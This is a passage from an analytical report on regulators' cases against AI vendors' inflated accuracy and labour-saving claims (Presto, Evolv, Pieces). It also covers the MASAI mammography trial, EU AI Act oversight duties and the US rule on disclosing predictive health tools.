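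A vendor can also run out of money. Nasdaq suspended trading in Presto's shares in August 2024. *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025) reports that the company sold its assets in December 2024 to a group led by the investment firm Remus Capital, which invested $18 million and kept the product, staff and customers under the name Presto Phoenix. Without a buyer, the restaurants might have lost their order-taking service at short notice.

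Workers employed by a vendor can provide good oversight. One team can serve many restaurants and move to whichever is busiest, which a single restaurant's staff cannot do. A restaurant that knows about the team can ask for a contract that keeps the team in place, or keep enough fallback staff to manage without it.

The SEC's case concerned investors, who had put about $65 million into Presto while it was making misleading statements. The findings do not establish what the restaurants believed or whether they employed fewer people as a result. The case is therefore strong evidence that Presto inflated its claims, but it provides no evidence that the restaurants reduced their oversight.

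### Evolv's promise to cut labour costs

Evolv, by contrast, told buyers how much labour they could save. Its scanner, Evolv Express, is a gate that students walk through without emptying their bags, while staff watch a tablet showing where any suspected weapon is. Evolv's *A safer world; a better student experience* advertises that the gate can screen up to 1,000 students in 15 minutes, so that schools need "far fewer systems and staff". In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, filed a complaint alleging that Evolv had misrepresented that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

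The school district in Utica, New York, relied on the first of these claims. WIBX reports that its board approved the purchase after hearing that the system would stop all weapons. In October 2022 a student got a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student. Officials then made the system more sensitive, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. According to Gizmodo, the scanners missed three more knives after the stabbing. The district decided to replace the scanners with metal detectors and hand-held wands.

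The false alarms matter because someone has to check each one. Suppose 1,000 students arrive in 15 minutes and each check takes a guard 30 seconds. If 5% of students set off an alarm, the checks take 25 minutes of work, and two guards can keep up. If half of them do, as may have happened in Utica, the checks take 250 minutes, and the school needs 17 guards. A school with only two would have to lower the scanner's sensitivity and let more knives through, so the scanner may not be able to save labour and catch nearly everything at the same time.

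In 2023 Evolv introduced a setting meant to detect more knives, but told schools that it would still miss some, would increase false alarms and might require more staff. It also suggested conveyor belts for harmless items. The FTC argued in its complaint, quoted by NBC Chicago, that these measures made schools even less likely to get "the claimed benefits of Express".

### Whether schools cut their guards

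The clearest reduction in staffing appears in Evolv's marketing. An Evolv case study describes Florence 1, a South Carolina school district that replaced over 100 metal detectors with 23 scanners and needed 86% fewer teachers and staff for screening. The number of machines fell by about 77%, so the number of staff per machine also fell, by roughly 40%. If these figures are right, a 70% saving was achievable for a district that already had metal detectors at many entrances. The figures do not show whether the smaller team found as many weapons, and the case study does not establish whether the district based the team's size on Evolv's promise or on its own experience with the machines.

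Other districts had to add staff. WSB-TV reports that Gwinnett County, Georgia, hired 15 contract officers to operate its first scanners and planned to add more. A Utah district that also relies on a private security company called staffing its "biggest pain point" in KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. In Louisville, Kentucky, a school official told PBS that each unit would need about three people and that existing safety measures would continue.

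Such schools risked hiring too few people for a new task. Louisville's staff estimated that the scanners would cost $17 million over five years, not counting the additional staff, according to Louisville Public Media (2023). Louisville Public Media's *How a tech company steered JCPS into a multimillion-dollar weapons detection deal* (2023) describes how the district's chief of staff and an Evolv saleswoman emailed almost daily for two weeks while they prepared the proposal to the school board. The chief of staff asked Evolv to list the limitations of its own product. The later call for bids included features and speeds from Evolv's marketing, along with the aim of "reducing the burden on security teams".

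This is good evidence that the district relied on what Evolv told it. But the chief of staff warned the board that laptops, water bottles and umbrellas set off the alarm, and the district knew it needed operators. The district maintains that its selection process was fair. There is no sign that it dismissed guards because of the 70% claim.

More states are pushing schools to install weapons detection systems, which still need staff. A school-safety expert told Education Week (2026) that operating the systems properly takes "an enormous amount of manpower".

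### The right to cancel

Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may make claims about detection, false alarms or labour costs only if it has competent and reliable evidence for them. Evolv also had to let some schools cancel their contracts within 60 days of receiving a notice. The right covered contracts signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023, but excluded buyers that had

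- run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying,
- bought 15 or more scanners, or
- added scanners more than 45 days after first using them.

Excluding schools that ran a pilot or later expanded makes sense if they had already learned from experience where the sales pitch was wrong. A month of use would show a school how often false alarms occur and how many staff it needs to handle them. It would show much less about missed weapons, because few students bring one and nobody records those that get through. Excluding large buyers is harder to justify on these grounds, since a big order does not prove that anyone tested the product.

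Evolv (2025) reports that only 65 customers were eligible to cancel and that five did, giving up 24 of the group's 237 scanners. Evolv presented this as proof of satisfaction, and four eligible customers bought more scanners. But a school that cancels has to find another way to screen students. All five asked to keep their scanners until the end of the school year, so even dissatisfied customers could not easily do without them.

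The FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 to bring the case but disagreed about this remedy. Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the agency's chair, supported it because Evolv was still holding schools to contracts it had allegedly won by deception. He called whether the law allowed the remedy "a closer question". Holyoak, another commissioner, objected that it "rewrites existing contracts". The dispute matters to deployers because an order that only restricts future advertising does not help a buyer already committed to several years of payments.

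### Pieces and an error rate of one in 100,000

Pieces, based in Dallas, drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same figure. A hallucination is an incorrect or misleading statement that an AI system makes up.

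Readers also need to know what Pieces counted when it calculated the rate. Pieces said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the limit applied to summaries, no more than about 54 of them would contain a severe hallucination. If it applied to individual statements, and each summary contained 50, there could be as many as 2,700 severe hallucinations. The number also depends on whether Pieces counted errors before or after a clinician corrected the draft.

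A hospital could hardly check the claim on its own. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, it would have to examine about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take one full-time employee 25,000 hours, or 12 years.

The rate could still affect how carefully doctors read. Suppose checking a summary costs $5 of a doctor's time, the doctor catches 80% of severe errors, and each missed error costs $50,000. Checking then breaks even at a severe error rate of 1 in 8,000. At the advertised rate, it costs more than it saves, while at 1 in 1,000 it saves eight times its cost. Pieces also advertised that its product drafted notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Writing a note is a different task from checking one, but a busy doctor who hears both claims has little encouragement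 to check.

The Texas Attorney General's Office said in September 2024 that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, at least four of which were sending patient data to Pieces in real time. Accounts of the settlement include no other measurement, so the true rate remains unknown. They also include no report of a hospital reducing its checks or of a faulty summary harming a patient.

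Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its rate accurately. It accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release. The company also stressed that it had not made a financial settlement, according to Healthcare Dive.

Whenever Pieces advertises such a rate, it must now disclose what the rate means and how it was calculated, according to Troutman Pepper (2024). Kelley Drye notes that an outside auditor's confirmation can replace these disclosures. Pieces must also tell current and future customers about harmful or potentially harmful uses of its products. These duties last five years, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), although Pieces says Texas can end them after one. Unlike the other two settlements, the agreement gives hospitals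 a way to find out what a rate measures before they decide how much to rely on it.

### What the cases cost and when they came

| | Presto | Evolv | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | SEC | FTC | Texas attorney general |
| Whom it mainly protected | Investors | School districts | Hospitals and their patients |
| Fine or payment to the authority | None | None | None |
| Other consequences | An order not to break the law again | Five cancelled contracts and evidence required for claims | Disclosure for up to five years |
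| Time from sale to settlement | About 28 months after it first installed its own system | 17 to 32 months after the eligible contracts | Unknown, but hospitals were already using the product |

The SEC took Presto's poor finances into account when it settled. Evolv expected its FTC settlement to reduce revenue by about $0.9 million over two years, according to edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies*, which reproduces part of Evolv's annual report. The company also faced legal expenses from an SEC investigation and lawsuits by shareholders. Those lawsuits may deter exaggeration more than the FTC's order does, but any damages would go to shareholders, not schools.

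A staffing mistake can become expensive well before these delays end. The hypothetical deployer that loses $400,000 a month by dropping review would lose $6.8 million in 17 months and $12.8 million in 32. None of the three settlements compensated a deployer for such losses or paid to rehire anyone.

The authorities could also act on the misleading statement alone, as in the California case against Tesla, without proving that a deployer had cut its oversight. This makes enforcement easier, but the cases leave little evidence about staffing because investigators don't need to collect it.

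### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The SEC issued the Presto order in the last days of the Biden administration. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) saw no evidence that new leadership would change the agency's approach. In a similar case in April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. Saniger had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors, many of them in the Philippines, did the work by hand.

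The FTC also continued to challenge claims about accuracy. In 2025 it settled with Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent tests on general text had found it 53% accurate. The same year, the FTC sued Air AI, which sold small businesses a conversational agent that was supposed to replace human representatives. That complaint was mainly about promised earnings and refunds, so it is only partly a case about staffing.

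In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders that require Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total. It alleged that they had deceived customers about an "Active Listening" marketing service that supposedly used AI. The case shows that the agency still acts on false capability claims made to businesses, and sometimes obtains money, although the claims in this case did not concern accuracy rates or job cuts.

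In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy that addresses a different concern about accuracy. Companies that "alter or steer" an AI model's outputs to comply with state laws could be deceiving consumers under the policy (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) reports that the risk arises when developers do not clearly disclose such changes. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, urge the agency to withdraw the proposal and return to protecting consumers. The policy would not require vendors to tell buyers how often their systems fail or how many people help operate them.

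Another part of the FTC's position may put more pressure on deployers. In October 2026, Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A view from DC* that a company's liability under consumer-protection law extends to what its autonomous agents do. This could make a company pay for failures that its customers would otherwise bear, which would lower its break-even failure rate and give it more reason to keep reviewers.

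## A mammography trial that measured reliability before reducing human reading

A hospital would have had to examine about 300,000 summaries to confirm the error rate Pieces advertised. Few deployers could do that, but researchers in southern Sweden ran a very large test before recommending less human checking in breast-cancer screening. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, they randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to have their scans read with or without AI.

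### Two readers for every scan

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists (doctors who interpret scans) examine every screening mammogram. In Skåne, where the trial took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's decision. When a scan is hard to judge, two radiologists discuss it at a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

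The second reading rarely changes the outcome. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one for every 2,300 extra readings. A health service may well consider that worthwhile, but many countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain it. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists in* puts the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 29%. Screening programmes therefore had a strong reason to cut the second reading, regardless of what vendors told them.

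They also had evidence that AI might make this possible. In studies of old mammograms, AI systems had been about as accurate as radiologists. But such studies can't show how radiologists will behave when they use the software. According to Lång and colleagues, an earlier generation of mammography software had increased false positives and costs, and its use "could ultimately not be justified".

### How the risk score divided the work

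In the MASAI trial, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned each woman to a group after a radiographer had taken the images. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10.

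Radiologists could see the score. On scans that scored 8 or more, Transpara also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists looked at the marks only after examining the scan without them. They were instructed to recall the women with the riskiest 1% of scans unless the alarm was obviously false. Scans that the software failed to score got the standard double reading. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so nobody could choose the easier work.

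Lång and colleagues published a table of figures for each risk level among the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The table omits 306 women whose scans received no score.

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

A second radiologist can add only the cancers that the first one missed. Among the scans that scored 1 to 7, the first radiologist found one cancer in about 5,100, so a second would probably have found very few more. Most of the trial's reduction in reading came from these scans.

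MASAI did not test leaving low-scoring scans without any human reading. A radiologist found the six cancers in the first row. Radiologists also recalled 440 women whose scans had scored 1 to 9, 114 of them because of symptoms they had reported, such as a lump. Software that analyses only the image can't take account of reported symptoms.

### More cancers from fewer readings

The analysis in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) includes all but 19 of the women in the trial.

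| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (recalled, but no cancer found) | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists in the AI group made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference in cancers (*p* = 0.002). The researchers counted readings but did not time them, so the time saved could be smaller if radiologists took longer over scans because nobody else would see them. At the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, the saving is about 970 hours, or roughly six months of one radiologist's work.

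### Cancers that appeared between screenings

Finding more cancers doesn't prove that the radiologists missed fewer. If a radiologist clears a scan that contains a cancer, the mistake may not come to light until the woman notices a lump months later. Doctors call this an interval cancer, meaning one that emerges after a clear screening and before the next is due. Interval cancers tend to have a worse prognosis than those found at screening.

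Some interval cancers grow so fast that no reader could have seen them on the earlier scan. Random assignment should divide these about equally between the groups, so a higher interval cancer rate in the AI group would suggest that its radiologists were overlooking more cancers. The researchers therefore made this rate the trial's main outcome, though they had to wait two years after the last screening to measure it.

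*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 cases) and 1.76 in the control group (93 cases). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end, just within the limit, corresponds to about one additional interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened.

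The result therefore supports the claim that reduced reading was not much worse than double reading, but does not establish that it was better. A difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.41). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless states that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, so buyers can encounter an inflated claim even when the trial behind it measured carefully.

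The 20% limit is also looser than it sounds. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous scan. If a quarter of the control group's 93 interval cancers had shown such signs, its radiologists had overlooked about 23 visible cancers. The limit allowed about 19 more interval cancers, and if all of them had been overlooked in the same way, the number of overlooked visible cancers would have risen by about 80%. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, but a health service that wanted a stricter limit would have needed a bigger trial.

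Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have been discovered within two years without AI. Some would have appeared later, and finding them early may have helped the women a good deal. Others might never have caused harm, in which case they were overdiagnosed and the women had treatment they did not need.

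This concern is greatest for in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. The AI group had 68 of them, compared with 45 in the control group. But about half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade, which are more dangerous, and most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets this pattern as a sign of real benefit. The next screening rounds should help settle the matter, because any cancers that radiologists found early in the AI group should be missing from its later totals.

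The trial's sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The same uncertainty affects these figures because every overdiagnosed cancer raises sensitivity, though it does not raise the interval cancer rate.

### Why this reduction was defensible

The control group let the researchers attribute differences to the new way of reading. Michigan could not do the same for its fraud investigators, because it had not assigned their cases at random. Commonwealth Bank had no second phone line without the bot, so it could not measure how many calls it would otherwise have received. The control group in Malmö also meant that half of the scans still needed double reading throughout the trial, so the clinic could have returned to it without first hiring anyone.

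Interval cancers gave the researchers a count of failures that did not depend on the radiologists noticing their own mistakes. Women who fall ill see a doctor, and Sweden registers their cancers whether or not anybody is checking the screening programme. Few deployers have as good a record of failures; a company that stops reviewing invoices, for example, has no register of the incorrect ones.

The researchers fixed the limits on harm in advance, so they could not lower the standard after seeing the results. The Phoenix executives had lowered theirs by dropping functions and tests to keep to their budget. Besides applying the 20% limit, the researchers could stop the trial early if radiologists in the AI group found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about 5 in normal practice. The actual figure was 6.1, but this check came late, after 80,033 women had joined. If detection had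 been as low as 3, radiologists would already have missed about 80 cancers they would normally have found. The clinic did monitor the overall recall rate throughout, which might have given an earlier warning.

A human reader still examined every scan and made the final decision. Sky News' *AI-assisted mammograms result in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers, study suggests* (2026) reports Gommers' view that at least one radiologist remains necessary. A reader who sees a score of 2 may look less carefully, just as people in the experiments relied more on a model with a high stated accuracy. Lång and colleagues expected the scores to influence radiologists and designed the trial to use that influence, hoping that low scores would prevent needless recalls and high scores would make readers more alert. The trial measured the radiologists and the software together, so its results include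 any harm from reduced attention during those 20 months.

Public bodies and the Swedish Cancer Society paid for the trial, and ScreenPoint Medical provided technical support. One of the researchers, Solveig Hofvind, heads Norway's screening programme, which has a research agreement with ScreenPoint.

### Limits of the evidence

All the readings took place at one clinic in Malmö, with one make of X-ray machine and one version of the software. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read a scan alone. A screening programme with less experienced staff might get worse results from the same software.

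Cutting the number of readings could also reduce the experience that helped radiologists work safely with fewer readings. Twelve of the radiologists read at least 5,000 cases a year. If a clinic cuts readings by 44% and keeps the same staff, a radiologist who read 5,000 will read about 2,800, and most of those scans will already have a low score. At AccComp, the accounting firm, skills faded over seven years of reliable automation, and MASAI was too short to detect a similar decline. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety may lead radiologists to rely too much on AI over time.

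Nearly five years passed between the first woman's scan in April 2021 and the interval cancer results in January 2026. By then, the trial's version of Transpara, 1.7.0, was old. The researchers are keeping the mammograms so that they can run updated software on them and compare its scores with the known outcomes. This is much quicker than another trial and would show whether an update had started to give cancers low scores. It would not show how radiologists respond to the new scores, and Lång and colleagues say that any clinic using such a system needs to monitor its performance continuously.

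Most buyers also can't afford a trial this large and need a cheaper acceptance test. England's new trial of AI in breast screening will cost £10 million for nearly 700,000 women, or about £14 each, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Whether the Swedish method saves money overall is still unknown. Lång says in The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* that researchers have yet to study its cost-effectiveness.

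### What screening programmes have decided

ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because they are short of staff. ScreenPoint Medical's *AI can act as your second reader for breast cancer screening programmes* says that Transpara has worked as a second reader in Denmark since 2021 and now does so in over 60% of Danish screening and about 25% of Swedish screening. If the date is right, the first Danish clinics chose to use it before MASAI had any results.

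ScreenPoint cites MASAI on the same page, but MASAI's arrangement differs from having a program replace the second radiologist. The scans with the highest score, which contained 85% of the cancers found in the safety analysis, still had two human readers. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, is closer to what ScreenPoint sells. Healthcare in Europe reports that it tested AI as a replacement for one of the two radiologists in 55,581 women. One radiologist and the AI together recalled 1,556 women, while two radiologists recalled 1,629.

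In England the claim came before the evidence, but the National Health Service (NHS) has not acted on it. The UK government announced the English trial, called EDITH, in February 2025 in *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*. The announcement said the technology "enables just one" specialist to do the work of two safely, which the trial was meant to test, and that success could free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists. EDITH did not start until November 2026, in Cambridgeshire. Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* that at least one radiologist will read every image, and that the NHS will change its practice only if the evidence shows that AI-supported reading is as safe and effective as the current method.

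EDITH should also show whether the result depends on the product, which MASAI could not. The organisers will randomly assign one of several approved AI tools to each of about 30 screening centres, according to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast*. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

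Ireland's health service is still "exploring" AI for breast screening because of rising demand and a shortage of radiographers, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026). But radiographers take the images, and MASAI reduced only the work of the radiologists who read them.

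## Disclosure rules in the EU AI Act and in US health software

Buyers who can't run a trial like the Swedish one must rely largely on what the vendor tells them. The European Union and the United States both wrote rules requiring some vendors to tell buyers how well their systems perform. The EU has postponed its rules until at least December 2027, and the US government is withdrawing its own on 28 December 2026, so neither will be in force for most of 2027.

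### Four articles of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a medical device or another regulated product that needs independent assessment, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

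Four articles of the EU AI Act connect the vendor's claim to the deployer's oversight. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows them with the latest amendments. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate throughout its life, and the vendor must declare in the instructions for use how accurate it is and which metrics were used. Article 13 requires the instructions to also describe the measures for human oversight and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change the accuracy.

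Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the vendor to design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of the risk of overreliance, which the Act calls automation bias.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A vendor or deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whereas Presto, Evolv and Pieces paid no fines.

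### The postponement

These articles were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. A system already on the market by then will generally be exempt until its vendor significantly changes its design.

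The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A vendor that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. In 2023 the European Commission requested these standards by April 2025. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. Vendors still have no official standard for measuring the accuracy they will have to declare.

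The Omnibus also weakened a duty that covers ordinary AI systems as well as high-risk ones. Vendors and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, but a company with an ordinary customer-service chatbot has only the weaker duty.

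### A hiring tool under the Act

Suppose a European retailer buys a tool that reads job applications and forwards the promising ones to a recruiter. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so all four articles will apply from December 2027. The vendor tests the tool on past applications, finds it right 90% of the time and declares this in the instructions. The vendor also provides a button for reversing the tool's decisions and a warning about automation bias. The retailer assigns a trained recruiter with the authority to overrule the tool.

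Both companies appear to have complied, but the recruiter still doesn't know where to look for mistakes. If 10,000 people apply and 1,000 of them are suitable, each of these tools is 90% accurate:

| Tool | Suitable applicants forwarded | Suitable applicants rejected | Unsuitable applicants forwarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 100 | 900 |
| B | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| C, which rejects everyone | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

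With tool A, the recruiter mainly has to reject the unsuitable applicants the tool forwards. Tool B rejects half of the suitable applicants, and a recruiter who reads only the forwarded applications will never see them. The Act requires "relevant" accuracy metrics but lets the vendor choose them. A regulator could object to a misleading choice, but probably only after the sale, because vendors of recruitment tools assess their own compliance and no outside body has to check the figure first.

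The retailer's applicants may also differ from those in the vendor's test. If the test applications came from software companies, the tool may be less accurate for shop applicants. The vendor must disclose this if it is known or foreseeable, but a vendor that never tested the tool on shop applicants may not know how much accuracy falls. Article 26 requires the retailer to monitor the tool based on the vendor's instructions, but does not expressly require the retailer to measure accuracy on its own applicants.

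The Act also doesn't fix how many people must check a hiring tool or how long they should spend on it. A recruiter who spent three minutes on each of the 9,000 applications that tool B rejects would need 450 hours, and the retailer may have allowed only ten hours. A regulator could argue that a recruiter with so little time lacks the "necessary support", but Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The Act sets a number only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

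A fixed staffing number for every system would be a poor rule, because failure rates and break-even rates differ between systems. The EU could instead have required deployers to justify their staffing with a measured failure rate. Without that requirement, the declared accuracy may be the only figure the retailer has, and a high figure may make recruiters less careful, as it did in the speed-dating experiment.

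### Systems outside the high-risk class

Most of the systems in the earlier sections would escape these four articles even if their deployers had been in the EU.

| System | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving | The four articles do not apply directly | Separate vehicle laws cover cars |
| Phoenix | Outside | It calculated pay using fixed rules |
| MiDAS | Probably outside | Its use is on the list, but it followed fixed rules |
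| Back-office robots and FAMSyst | Outside | They follow fixed rules, and bookkeeping is not on the list |
| Customer-service agents at Klarna, CBA and Salesforce | Outside | Answering customers is not on the list |
| Presto Voice | Outside | Taking restaurant orders is not on the list |
| Evolv Express | Probably outside | Screening bags for weapons is not on the list |
| Pieces | Depends on its intended purpose | It would be high-risk if it were a medical device that needed independent assessment |
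| Transpara | High-risk from August 2028 | It is a medical device |

MiDAS is the most troubling omission. Annex III includes AI systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, which is close to what MiDAS did. But MiDAS only followed rules written by people, and the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include such software. A government could therefore repeat Michigan's mistake without breaking any of the four articles, though other laws might still prevent it.

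The EU expects to add requirements corresponding to Articles 8–15 of the AI Act to its vehicle laws "in due course". Those articles include the duties to declare accuracy and design for human oversight, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. Private motorists would not have those duties anyway, because the Act does not count people who use a system for personal purposes as deployers.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI meant only for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience. Because the vendor determines the intended purpose, it can sometimes avoid the high-risk class by describing its product modestly. This gives vendors a rare incentive not to exaggerate, but a buyer of a product outside that class may receive no declaration of its accuracy.

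### The Epic sepsis model

American hospitals learned how much a vendor's accuracy figure can differ from their own results when they used a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic health records, supplied the program to hundreds of hospitals. The program calculates a risk score from a patient's record and can alert staff when the score is high.

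Epic reported that its sepsis prediction model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

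In every 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 patients developed sepsis. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model would have flagged about 181 patients, 22 of whom had sepsis. It would have missed the other 44 patients with sepsis. Doctors and nurses would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and could not have relied on the absence of an alert to rule sepsis out.

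Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Results also depend on which predictions researchers count, because late ones can improve a model's score without helping anyone. The gap therefore does not prove that Epic reported its own results falsely. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on a larger set of Michigan patients. Its AUC was 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after doctors began treatment, it did about as well as chance.

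Neither study examined staffing. The model added alerts to existing care, and there is no evidence that Epic's figure led a hospital to employ fewer nurses. The results also describe an old version of the model, which Epic overhauled in 2022. *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (Ross, 2022) reports that the company changed the definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. By giving that advice, Epic acknowledged that a model's accuracy in one hospital may not carry over to another.

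### The American rule for predictive tools

The US government responded to the spread of such tools with a disclosure rule. Its health technology office, ONC, certifies electronic record software, and more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). From January 2025, vendors that supplied a predictive tool as part of certified software had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, which ONC calls source attributes. These include who developed and paid for the tool, its intended use, training data, known risks and performance. The descriptions had to be in plain language and available on screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

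The rule required vendors to report how a tool performed on its test data, but it had a large gap, because *Decision support interventions* (2024) allows them to state that results on outside data are not available. If nobody had tested Epic's model independently, its source attributes could have contained the higher figure with no warning that the model might do worse elsewhere. But a hospital that saw "not available" would at least have known to run its own test.

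In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove the source attributes and the requirement that vendors manage the risks of their predictive tools. The full proposal would have eliminated 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that the final rule, which ONC released on 26 October 2026, eliminates only 14 criteria but still removes both requirements for predictive tools. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the effective date as 28 December.

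### Whether anyone used the information

ONC argued that people did not use the source attributes. In its proposal (Federal Register, 2025), it said it had "no publicly available evidence" that even one doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. It had also found no research showing that the information helped hospitals choose or use AI better. ONC had once estimated that the rule could save up to $3 billion over ten years by leading hospitals to better sepsis models, but it now understood that such benefits were not appearing.

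This is weak evidence that nobody read the information. The requirement had been in force for less than a year, and a hospital has no reason to report that an employee viewed it. ONC also relied on vendors' reports that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information. The reports are plausible, but vendors wanted the requirement removed. They could have supported their case by publishing how often users opened the attributes, if their software recorded it.

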